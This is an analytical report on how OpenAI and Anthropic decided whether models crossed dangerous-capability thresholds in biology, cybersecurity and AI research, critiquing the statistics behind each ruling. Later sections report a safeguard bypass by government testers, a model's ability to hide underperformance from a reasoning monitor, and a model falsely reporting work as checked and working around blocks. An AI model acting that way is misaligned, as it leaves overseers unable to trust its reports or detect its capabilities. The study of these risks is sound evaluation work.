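A developer can avoid some of these problems by measuring directly whether people achieve more with a model's help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in biology. The researchers gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through five tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence. A random half could use only the internet, with AI tools blocked. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that normally block dangerous requests switched off. Nobody taught the participants any techniques or told them which materials to use.

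Hong and colleagues registered the trial before it began. The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference this small.

This is weak evidence that the models gave novices no meaningful help, because only four people in one group and five in the other succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The value of u in the decision rule was therefore far too large. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the success rate by three-quarters or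 more than doubled it.

Other results favour the AI group, 68.8% of whom completed the cell task, against 55.3% of the internet group. That difference just misses the usual standard of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. Someone could quote this last comparison to rate the models as dangerous, or the 5.2% and 6.6% to clear them. Because the researchers put the main outcome on record beforehand, a reader can tell which comparison they chose before they saw the data.

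Hong and colleagues then pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI help multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Whether that crosses a threshold depends on how much help counts as "meaningful", the word in OpenAI's High threshold for biology. Fitting a bell curve to the logarithm of the estimate gives these rough probabilities:

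| Increase in success that would count as meaningful | Probability that the true increase is larger |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 41% |
| 2 times | 13% |
| 3 times | 1% |

The trial rules out meaningful help from these models for these participants if that means tripling the success rate, but it is inconclusive if doubling is enough. A developer that considered a missed crossing ten times as bad as a false alarm would treat the models as over the threshold, because the 13% probability of a crossing is above the break-even point of 9%. It would do so even though the trial's headline result was that AI made no significant difference.

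These figures also reflect weak elicitation. Participants received four hours of training in using AI models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded a picture of their work for a model to examine. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. More skilled users might have got much more out of the same models, though the participants who used them most did no better on the cell task. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their results as a worst-case estimate.

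Models have also improved since the trial. Participants got access to GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, about two weeks before the trial ended, and the results came out the following February. A developer using them to clear a model from late 2026 would need to add a margin for more than a year of progress, and the trial cannot be used to estimate the size of that margin.

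## How OpenAI ruled on cybersecurity capability in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI rated its best coding model below High for cybersecurity in December 2025, treated its successor as High in February 2026, and rated GPT-6 Astra Critical in September. The February decision followed a gain of a few points on a small test. Astra was far ahead of earlier models, but it was unclear whether the systems it broke into were defended well enough to count.

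### From test results to a ruling

OpenAI's staff set out the evidence about a model in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group. The group uses "holistic judgment" to find that the model has crossed a threshold, find that it has not, or ask for more research. It then makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) gives a fairly detailed account of one such review. The group looked at "the totality of the evidence" on this coding model and recommended against a High rating for cybersecurity. It also advised the leadership to make the cybersecurity tests harder, invest faster in safeguards, and keep checking that outside testers were drawing out the models' full abilities. It suggested exploring whether OpenAI should look for kinds of cyber harm other than the two in the framework. Several of these recommendations suggest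 doubts about the evidence, but the group still ruled the model below High instead of asking for more research.

### Precautionary classification

OpenAI may rate a model High without believing that it has the capability in question. In July 2025, the company released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and operate a computer for its user. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it applied the High safeguards for biology. It had been preparing since at least June, when it outlined the safeguards it was strengthening as its models approached the threshold.

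OpenAI has kept the biology rating for the main models it has released since. Fourteen months later, it was still treating Astra as High in biology as a precaution, and added that laboratory studies of how much the model helps people "may ultimately change this conclusion". Elsewhere in the same system card, it wrote that Astra "reaches" High in biology, a stronger claim than its evidence supports.

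Later in September, OpenAI released two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and treated both as High despite their weaker results. Each reached the indicative threshold on only two of the four biology tests, though Sol scored 79.2% on a third, where the threshold was 80%. (Counting refusals as correct answers might have raised Sol's score above it.) Treating such models as High is a sensible default while nobody has shown that they lack the capability, but it means that a reader can't infer much from the rating about how capable a particular model is.

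### Two models just below High

OpenAI called both GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released in November 2025, and GPT-5.2-Codex, released in December, "very capable" in cybersecurity, but rated neither High. Both times, it predicted that its models would soon cross the High threshold.

OpenAI was using three tests: professional capture-the-flag challenges, CVE-Bench, and a set of simulated networks called Cyber Range. It reported that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max fell short on the first two. It explained that even occasional mistakes, if they form a consistent pattern, are incompatible with large-scale attacks. This is plausible, because someone attacking thousands of targets could be noticed at any of them.

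Irregular, the security company that tests models for OpenAI, found GPT-5.1-Codex-Max no better than the older GPT-5. The new model solved 17 of Irregular's 18 easy challenges, 9 of the 17 medium ones and none of the 6 hard ones, while GPT-5 had solved 17, 11 and 1. On OpenAI's own tests, the new model was clearly ahead. Elicitation may explain why the two companies' results differed. OpenAI credited much of the improvement to compaction, which lets a model keep working on a task after it has filled its working memory, and Irregular did not have time to experiment much with compaction.

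A month later, GPT-5.2-Codex set a record on the capture-the-flag challenges but missed the threshold on CVE-Bench, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025). OpenAI does not mention a miss on either of the other tests, so the CVE-Bench result seems to have kept the model below High.

The table compares these two models with GPT-5.3-Codex, which followed in February. OpenAI added four Cyber Range scenarios for that release, so the table gives results for the 11 older scenarios and for all 15.

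| Model | Capture-the-flag | CVE-Bench | Cyber Range, 11 scenarios | Cyber Range, 15 scenarios | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Below threshold | Below threshold | 9 (82%) | 9 (60%) | Not High |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No miss reported | 87%, below threshold | 8 (73%) | 8 (53%) | Not High |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Passed | 90%, passed | 10 (91%) | 12 (80%) | Treated as High |

OpenAI has not published the CVE-Bench threshold, but these rulings indicate roughly where it is. If the company used the same threshold in December and February, and if GPT-5.2-Codex also scored 87% in December, the threshold is above 87% and no higher than 90%. The gap between the two models' scores is well within the margin of error for a test this small.

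OpenAI therefore had little statistical basis for putting these two models on opposite sides of the threshold using CVE-Bench alone. A score just above or below the threshold doesn't establish whether a model has the capability. If OpenAI had applied its February reasoning in December, it would arguably have treated GPT-5.2-Codex as High too.

The Cyber Range results better support the different rulings. GPT-5.3-Codex solved five scenarios that GPT-5.2-Codex had failed. It failed only one that GPT-5.2-Codex had solved, and GPT-5.2-Codex had solved that one by an unintended route that OpenAI later closed.

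Cyber Range scores also depend on which scenarios OpenAI includes. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's score fell from 82% to 60% when OpenAI added four scenarios, all of which the model failed. With a fixed threshold of 75%, the same model would have been above the threshold in December and below it in February. OpenAI hasn't explained whether it adjusts the threshold when it adds scenarios.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the first High rating

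On 5 February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity, the first model to be treated this way. It had passed all three tests, a result OpenAI considers "necessary but not sufficient" for High.

OpenAI's rulings up to this point fit the rule that a model missing any of the three thresholds is below High, while a model passing all three gets the High safeguards because High is no longer ruled out. In practice, passing the tests was enough to trigger the safeguards, but "not sufficient" to show that a model really has the capability.

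OpenAI also had some evidence that didn't depend on the exact scores. In one Cyber Range scenario, the model must work out that a server is running altered software, find a copy of that software, discover its flaw and exploit it. Earlier models had done this only when OpenAI supplied some of the technical details, but GPT-5.3-Codex did it without help. In another scenario, it was the first model OpenAI had seen reliably control a machine over an unstable connection, which takes a lot of persistence and trial and error.

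Irregular's results were much less clear. GPT-5.3-Codex beat GPT-5.2-Codex on simulated network attacks (86% to 68%), but did slightly worse at finding and exploiting flaws (72% to 75%) and about the same at avoiding detection (53% to 52%). It solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, a test of long attacks with many stages. Irregular's figures also vary with the set-up. GPT-5.2-Codex scored 79% on the network attacks in December, but 68% when Irregular ran it again for the February comparison.

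Giving Irregular's tests more weight could have kept GPT-5.3-Codex below High. In November, Irregular had treated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's failure on every hard challenge as a sign that the model could not automate serious attacks. In February, OpenAI did not let GPT-5.3-Codex's failures on CyScenarioBench outweigh its own three tests. That is reasonable if the aim is not to miss a dangerous model, since a failed test can always result from poor elicitation. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tested GPT-5.3-Codex and saw it produce new findings after tens of hours and more than 50 million tokens, so shorter tests may well have understated its abilities.

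### Astra in August and September

OpenAI's next important ruling was on the Critical threshold. It had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, its leading model before Astra, High but not Critical. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical for Astra, but it published no scores. It had reached this conclusion the previous night, after a few days of what it called preliminary evaluations and some expert assessments.

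On 1 September, OpenAI went further and announced that Astra "meets" the threshold. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported that OpenAI had never designated a model Critical before.

#### Benchmarks

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test based on 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The model receives a description of each flaw and the code that fixed it, then tries to build a working attack. The graders give partial credit for intermediate steps and full credit if any of five attempts succeeds completely.

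OpenAI suspected that contamination had raised the score, because Astra may have learned about these flaws in training. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then succeeded with a different published flaw that it recalled.

OpenAI therefore built a new set from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's knowledge cutoff. OpenAI reports a success rate of 31.5% on this set. During the test, Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported before.

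It is tempting to blame contamination for the whole drop from 100% to 31.5%, but the scoring is probably different too. Since 31.5% of 20 isn't a whole number, the new figure is presumably an average over repeated attempts, whereas ExploitBench counts the best of five. If Astra had a 31.5% chance of success on every flaw, its chance of at least one success in five attempts would be

1 − (1 − 0.315)⁵ ≈ 85%,

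and partial credit would raise the score further. If it always succeeded on some flaws and never on others, the best-of-five figure would still be 31.5%. Without results for each flaw, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the 100% was due to contamination.

#### Expert-led assessments

OpenAI's experts also set Astra to work on a widely used browser and the core of an operating system, both of which the company describes as hardened. They could supervise the model for safety and check its results, but could not give it ideas or steer its research. Astra started with a goal, the source code and standard research tools, and could divide the work among up to 64 copies of itself.

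Astra found previously unknown flaws in both products, an operating system and a browser, and built working attacks on them. On the operating system, it went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control within 12 hours. The browser attack took 41 hours. That includes 12 hours spent adapting the attack after experts found that its first target lacked some of the released version's protections. OpenAI has withheld the products' names and the technical details.

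These assessments are better evidence of a Critical capability than a benchmark score is, since a working attack on current software shows directly that the model can produce one. But they covered only two products, and the threshold refers to "many" systems. The experts also had to ask Astra to adapt its browser attack, which could count as human intervention. They gave it no technical help, so most people would probably still call the work autonomous.

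#### Irregular's tests

Irregular added evidence from a wider range of products. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in FrontierCyber, a test using real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra's successes included attacks through previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. Astra also solved nine of ten challenges at least once on CyScenarioBench, where GPT-5.3-Codex had solved none in February.

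However, Irregular saw no successful attack on a "fully hardened" target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest FrontierCyber challenges. OpenAI's Critical threshold also requires success against hardened systems. If "hardened" there meant the same as Irregular's "fully hardened", Irregular's tests would count against the ruling. Irregular may use a stricter definition, which would make its results compatible with OpenAI's, but OpenAI doesn't explain the difference.

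#### What changed in 25 days

OpenAI kept the threshold unchanged, repeating the same definition in August and September. In September, it attributed its greater confidence to additional evidence and evaluations. It hasn't said which results it already had on 7 August. Since the new V8 set is supposed to cover flaws disclosed from June to August, OpenAI probably finished building it after the first announcement. The expert assessments could have come before or after that announcement.

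It is therefore hard to judge how close the decision was in early August. OpenAI may have had ambiguous results that later tests resolved, or strong results that it wanted to check before making such a serious claim.

### Whether High and Critical required the same proof

OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it couldn't rule out that the model met the High threshold. It formally designated Astra as Critical only after concluding that the model met the Critical threshold. Judging by the wording alone, OpenAI wanted more proof for Critical than for High.

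That would be the wrong way round if it delayed the safeguards. A missed Critical capability could do more harm than a missed High one, so a developer should be willing to act on a lower probability. But in August, while OpenAI still could not rule out Critical, it tightened security around Astra and paused internal work that did not comply. At both levels, "cannot rule out" was enough for OpenAI to protect the model during development.

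It may not have been enough for the formal rating. If the later tests had been inconclusive, OpenAI would have had to either designate Astra Critical as a precaution or release it as a High model despite some doubt. OpenAI's treatment of GPT-5.3-Codex is a precedent for the precautionary designation, but the company has not committed to following it.

The methods also differed. For High, OpenAI had three indicative thresholds, though it kept the numbers private. For Critical, it used six automated tests and the expert assessments. It had retired CVE-Bench and its capture-the-flag challenges because its models scored too high on them for the results to be informative. OpenAI has published no passing score for any of the six tests or the expert assessments, so nobody outside the company can tell what results would have led it to rule that Astra was below Critical.

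Pre-registration matters less when a model has produced a working attack on current software, because there is no cut-off score to change after the tests. But someone still has to decide how many such attacks are enough to meet the threshold, and OpenAI could have written that number down beforehand.

### Models that OpenAI placed below Critical

OpenAI's rulings on weaker models give some idea of where it sets the boundary between High and Critical. On 22 September, it rated GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna High but not Critical, and reported that the Safety Advisory Group had "sufficient evidence" to recommend this. This wording suggests that the group needed positive evidence that the models were below Critical, as one would expect under a precautionary approach.

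OpenAI relied mainly on a comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had already placed below Critical. GPT-6 Sol performed about as well as that model, and GPT-6 Luna did worse. Comparing models is quick and doesn't require a numerical threshold. But if OpenAI had misjudged GPT-5.6 Sol, it would repeat the mistake with every model it compared with GPT-5.6 Sol.

The next table gives scores for Astra and for two models below Critical. ExploitGym tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. SEC-bench Pro tests whether a model can find flaws in the software browsers use to run JavaScript, and Sandbox Bench tests whether it can attack software similar to OpenAI's own. Astra's ExploitGym score comes from Atom Heart Magazine's *OpenAI lancia GPT-6 Cyber*, an Italian article about a later model.

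| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol (High) | GPT-6 Sol (High) | Astra (Critical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC-bench Pro | 79.1% | 66.3% | 85.4% |
| ExploitGym | 30.3% | 22.1% | 42.4% |
| ExploitBench | Not given | 81.7% | 100% |
| New V8 set | Not given | 5.5% | 31.5% |
| Sandbox Bench | 1 of 22 | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |

The size of Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol depends heavily on the test. On SEC-bench Pro, Astra scored only about six points higher, and from that result alone one might put the two models in the same category. On Sandbox Bench, Astra solved ten targets and GPT-5.6 Sol solved one. If the models were equally capable and the targets were independent, a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

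The new V8 set also separates the models much better than ExploitBench does. GPT-6 Sol scored 81.7% on ExploitBench and Astra scored 100%, but on the newer flaws Astra's success rate was nearly six times as high as GPT-6 Sol's. A developer that used only the older test could easily have placed both models on the same side of the capability threshold.

The comparison between GPT-6 Sol and its predecessor also depends on how much computing power each model uses. On ExploitGym, GPT-5.6 Sol reached a higher maximum score but used far more tokens. When both models used a similar number of tokens, GPT-6 Sol did better. An attacker with a limited budget might therefore achieve more with the newer model, even though OpenAI saw no clear improvement overall.

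### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had access to both GPT-5.3-Codex and Astra before release. The institute's results in OpenAI's system cards mainly concern safeguards and monitoring, so they are only indirect evidence of whether either model had crossed a capability threshold.

The institute spent about ten hours looking for ways past GPT-5.3-Codex's safeguards. According to OpenAI, the institute developed a single method that obtained forbidden answers to 77.8% of a set of cybersecurity requests, given up to 200 attempts at each. Because the safeguards could be bypassed, it matters more whether the model really had the High capability they were meant to contain.

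When a model scores low on a test, evaluators often read its written reasoning to check whether it was trying its best. The institute found that Astra had much more control over this reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol, following instructions about it in 93% of samples, compared with 48%. Astra could also solve much harder maths problems without writing any reasoning. The institute concluded that these abilities could help Astra evade monitoring, but it had limited time and did not test whether they would.

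OpenAI tested deliberate underperformance by telling Astra to do badly on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge. The model's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read only its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform in secret.

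Underperformance doesn't weaken the Critical ruling on cybersecurity, since it can only make a score too low. It is more of a problem for OpenAI's rulings that Astra was below the Critical threshold in biology and the High threshold in AI research. OpenAI had asked for the underperformance it saw, and there is no evidence that Astra deliberately failed the biology or AI research tests. But a low score is weaker evidence of low capability when a model is able to hide what it can do.

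### Rulings since October 2026

Astra is no longer OpenAI's only Critical model. In October, Help Net Security reported that GPT-6.1 Terra also met the cybersecurity threshold. On 5 November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra for security researchers, to a small group of approved customers. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑6 Cyber*, describes it as a model trained to find exploitable flaws while staying within the limits researchers set. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the model is rated Critical, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, was rated High.

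The decision on GPT-6 Cyber was clear because it is based on a model that OpenAI had already designated Critical. There was also much more evidence of what it could do to real products. OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, all of which its developer, Mozilla, classed as high severity. It also helped them develop working attacks for 948 flaws in Linux, an operating system that runs many of the world's servers. GPT-5.6 Sol had managed 166 with the same testing system, as Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó un modelo de IA que halló 81 fallas graves* (2026) reports.

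Infobae notes that OpenAI measured the model's benchmark scores itself. Mozilla's assessment of the Firefox flaws is more independent, and similar confirmation would help settle future close calls. Even so, the flaws, though numerous, were in two products, and the Critical threshold is based on the number of systems rather than the number of flaws.

Irregular also tested GPT-6 Cyber, which solved all 11 CyScenarioBench scenarios (Astra solved 8) but only 90 of the 288 challenges in an enlarged FrontierCyber (Astra solved 96). Atom Heart Magazine reports that GPT-6 Cyber failed all 15 of the hardest challenges and could not beat the fully hardened targets. OpenAI has now rated two models Critical despite this result, so a Critical rating evidently does not require success against the best-defended systems in Irregular's tests.

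## How Anthropic and Google DeepMind rule on results near a threshold

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of safeguards for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* reported that Anthropic was not certain Opus 4 could do this but had not ruled it out. OpenAI made a similar decision two months later, when it treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology.

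### Claude Opus 4

Much of the doubt came from an uplift trial, which measures how much a model improves people's performance. Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while other groups could also use a Claude model without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

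The control group scored 25% on average and the Opus 4 group 63%, which Anthropic reported as 2.53 times as high. Anthropic's threat analysis had set the acceptable limit at 2.8 times and the level of significant additional risk at 5 times. Opus 4 was within the acceptable range, but Anthropic judged it too close to the limit to rule out the capability, in effect applying a guard band below 2.8.

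Anthropic did not publish a width for this guard band, but its figures allow a rough check. It gave both averages as plus or minus 13 points. If this is the spread among participants, and each group had nine people, the standard error of each average is about 4.3 points. The relative error of the ratio is then

√((4.3 ÷ 25)² + (4.3 ÷ 63)²) ≈ 0.19,

and the chance that the true ratio was above 2.8 is about 29%. For Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model that Anthropic released at the same time, the ratio was 1.70 and the same calculation gives less than 1%. Anthropic judged that Sonnet 4 did not need the stricter safeguards. A developer that regarded a missed crossing as ten times as bad as a false alarm, and so acted on any probability above 9%, would have made the same two decisions.

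No model could have reached the upper cut-off of 5 times the control group's score, because the control group scored 25% and a perfect score would have been only 4 times as high. Anthropic's alternative cut-off was a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means a gap of 80 percentage points, it was also out of reach, because the largest possible gap was 75. The trial could clear a model or leave the question open, but it could not show that a model had the capability.

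Anthropic also had two automated tests of long virology tasks, each with one cut-off for ruling the capability out and another for ruling it in.

| Test | Rules out | Rules in | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift trial | 2.8 times or less | 5 times or more | 1.70 times | 2.53 times |
| Virology task 1 | Below 50% | Above 80% | 55% | 83% |
| Virology task 2 | Below 50% | Above 80% | 63.5% | 72% |

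Sonnet 4 was in the undecided range on both virology tasks, but its uplift was low and Deloitte's experts found it about as capable as an earlier model that Anthropic had already cleared. Opus 4 exceeded the upper cut-off on one task, and the experts thought it substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process. But everyone in the uplift trial made critical errors, including the people who used Opus 4, and Anthropic considers written plans a weak proxy for real attacks. If Anthropic had required proof of danger before adding safeguards, it could have released Opus 4 without them.

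Ho and Berg, writing for the research group Epoch AI, asked exactly how Anthropic had reached its conclusion. Outsiders can answer only in part, because Anthropic keeps some sensitive cut-offs and results in this area secret and has not explained how it weighs one test against another.

### How the automated tests stopped being useful

One of Anthropic's virology tests was already too easy when the company tested Opus 4, because an older model had beaten the average human expert on it. The problem spread in 2026. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February under the same Level 3 safeguards. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but thought Anthropic's process "is breaking down" and was not on track to give reliable answers for Opus 5.

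By June, Anthropic had largely run out of automated tests that could show a model was unable to speed up AI research dramatically. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 covers one model in two forms. Fable 5 is for general use and blocks some work in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5 has fewer restrictions and is only for vetted partners. Anthropic's AI research tests equate certain scores with a number of hours of human work. The table includes Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had assessed in April.

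| Task | Score equivalent to 40 hours of human work | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a piece of low-level code | 300 times | 399 times | 431 times |
| Forecasting a time series (lower is better) | Error below 5.3 | 4.55 | 4.51 |
| Writing a compiler for a new language | 90% of complex tests | 77.2% | 85.3% |

Mythos 5 beat the best human performance on every task in the full set except the compiler task. Anthropic still reports these scores so readers can compare models, but no longer relies on them to decide whether a model is below the threshold.

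Anthropic also found a fault in one of the tests, which measures how much a model can speed up the training of a small language model. Earlier runs had used whichever processor was available, so the scores depended partly on the hardware. When Anthropic reran the test on one type of processor, Mythos Preview's score rose from 42x to 61x and Opus 4's from 2.99x to 3.95x. The correction brought Opus 4 to within about 1% of the test's lowest cut-off, which is 4x. The error did not affect the ruling on Mythos 5, which scored 70x.

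Anthropic could avoid some of these difficulties when a new model was weaker than one it had already cleared. It took this approach with Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, neither of which was more capable overall than Mythos Preview. The approach saves a lot of testing but assumes that a model that is less capable overall is also less capable in the area the threshold covers. Anthropic could not use it for Mythos 5, its most capable model so far.

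#### Asking the staff

Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, and the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview had raised their output about fourfold, according to gentic.news.

Such estimates draw on experience of real work, an advantage over a test that has become too easy for models, but they can be badly wrong. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assesses Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, cites earlier METR research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Respondents have to imagine how much they would have done without the model, and staff at an AI company may have strong feelings about the product.

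Even an accurate answer of four would not show that AI progress had doubled. If a model makes people four times as fast at half of their work and doesn't affect the rest, the overall speed-up is 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 4), or 1.6. It would need to make them four times as fast at two-thirds of their work to double their output.

Research also depends on computing power, so in Anthropic's example, AI that speeds up only the work on algorithms has to triple the pace of that work to double the overall rate of progress. Doubling the rate means an 81-fold gain in one year. If computing power only triples, as in a normal year, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three normal years of improvement.

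### Mythos 5 and novel weapons

Anthropic's CB-2 threshold concerns models that could replace the rare specialists a well-resourced team would need to develop a novel biological or chemical weapon. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 was near the threshold but had not crossed it, and called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

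#### The evidence for a crossing

The strongest evidence came from a crop defense exercise. Six biologists with PhDs each teamed up with an expert in using language models, and each team planned how to protect crops against a hypothetical engineered strain of rice blast, a fungal disease. Three of the biologists were plant disease specialists, including two world-leading experts, and three were generalists. After 16 hours, two of the three generalist teams had produced better plans than all three specialist teams. The graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

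Anthropic took the result as a sign that access to Mythos 5 had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. That is plausible, but six teams are very few. If the model had made expertise irrelevant, generalists would take the top two places 20% of the time. If the specialists still had a modest advantage, this would happen less often but would not be very surprising. No team worked without the model, so the exercise did not measure how large the specialists' advantage would normally be, and the figure of 40 to 95 days is only an estimate.

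Mythos 5 also did well on a test from Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, which had given the same task to 57 people with expertise in both biology and machine learning. The task was to work out from a small set of measurements how RNA sequences affect an unnamed property, then design better sequences. The model's prediction score exceeded the 90th percentile of the human scores, and in one of its eight attempts it produced a better design than anyone in the group. Dyno had not published the sequences, so they are unlikely to have been in the model's training data. Anthropic considers this skill necessary for designing new biological threats but far from sufficient.

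Experts who tried to get dangerous help from Mythos 5 called it the strongest model they had tested. Several got work from it that they would otherwise have asked a specialist consultant to do.

#### The evidence against

Anthropic ran another trial in which five teams of three used the model to plan a catastrophic biological attack. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but every plan had critical gaps. A chemistry trial compared seven chemists who had the model with three who had only the internet. The model helped significantly, but it made arithmetic errors and had difficulty suggesting approaches not already in the published literature.

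Two weaknesses counted most against judging that the model had crossed the threshold. The model was good at extending published knowledge but rarely produced anything the experts considered new. It also had poor strategic judgment. It tended to accept the user's framing and sometimes carried out a plan after identifying flaws in it. Anthropic added that models usually perform worse in real work than in tests, and that getting the best scientific work from them still takes considerable skill.

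How much these weaknesses matter depends on what the missing specialist would have contributed. If a team mainly needs someone with original ideas, Mythos 5 seems a poor substitute. But a well-resourced team presumably has capable scientists who can spot a bad plan, and it may need a specialist mostly for detailed knowledge, which the model has. Anthropic could not build and test the model's designs, so it doesn't know whether they would work.

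#### Whether doubt should count as a crossing

Anthropic's statement about significant uplift is compatible with its ruling, because CB-2 is about replacing a specialist. A model that only speeds up a team with its own specialist does not meet the threshold. The ruling is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's view that Mythos 5 might now replace world-class experts "in a few areas". Anthropic ruled the model below CB-2 partly because it could not replace most kinds of expertise, but a weapons team only needs the kinds it lacks.

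The ruling also differs from the one on Opus 4. Anthropic gave Opus 4 the stricter safeguards because it could not show that the model was below the threshold, and it still assumes new models have CB-1 capabilities (help with known weapons) unless there is compelling evidence that they don't. It did not apply the same default to CB-2. If it had, a model near the threshold with substantial evidence on both sides would probably have counted as over it.

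Anthropic responded to this doubt by adding filters to Fable 5 that pass requests for advanced biology research to a weaker model. It also planned to give only vetted users access to the full capabilities. These measures offer less protection against theft. Anthropic kept its existing Level 3 security and acknowledged that a sophisticated state might have a significant chance of accessing the unprotected capabilities if it made a determined attempt.

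#### The models that followed

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July with less restrictive biology filters than Fable 5's because it judged Opus 5 to be somewhat weaker. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, noted that Opus 5 looked slightly better than Mythos 5 at virology, and asked why Fable needed the stricter filters if Opus didn't. Anthropic's explanation was that Opus 5 wasted effort checking its own work and made its designs too complicated. But it had also criticised Mythos 5 for over-complicated designs, so this is a fairly weak reason to treat the two models differently.

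Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, judged "with some uncertainty" that the company's new top model, Mythos 5.1, was also below CB-2. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reported that this model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold. This time Anthropic gave the Opus model the same expanded biology safeguards as Fable.

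Comparing each model with the last one is reasonable when the differences are small, but a series of modest improvements could cross the threshold without any single release appearing to cross it. Comparing every new model with Mythos 5 as well would make an unnoticed crossing less likely.

### Opus 5.5 and the speed of AI research

Anthropic ruled that Opus 5.5 was below its threshold for AI research. The company found that the model was far from able to replace Anthropic's scientists and engineers, and its internal measures showed no sustained doubling of the rate of progress that it could attribute to AI.

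Five days earlier, on 17 September, Anthropic had reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of it Claude led.

These claims can both be true. In the extreme case, where the 26% no longer takes the staff any time, they could do 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35, times as much work as before. If AI also made them 1.5 times as fast at everything else, they could do about twice as much. But doubling research would not double progress if computing power grew at its usual rate, for the reason given above.

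The rapid rise to 26% is still a warning sign. At 50%, the same calculation gives a doubling of research output before counting any help with the other half. The effects on progress may also take time to appear, because research that Claude led in August would mostly improve models that Anthropic finished later. The capabilities of Opus 5.5 are therefore weak evidence of how fast research was going when Anthropic released it.

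#### What the ruling is based on

Anthropic explained its reasoning most fully in June, when it ruled that Mythos 5 was below this threshold. It relied above all on its staff's daily experience with the model. To illustrate the model's limits, it used Claude to search 886 everyday uses for mistakes that a competent employee would not make or that were otherwise clear problems. In 41 cases, the model presented an unchecked guess as a fact. In 16, it reported that work was finished or checked when it was not, and in 9 it worked around a block instead of stopping. After one software release, the model reported that everything was healthy although it had checked for only one kind of error, and it later underestimated the number of errors by a factor of 20.

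These examples show that the model still needed supervision. They are weaker evidence of how far it was from replacing researchers, because Anthropic did not report how often its employees make similar mistakes. An unchecked guess in about 5% of uses might be tolerable if the model was much faster and cheaper than a person.

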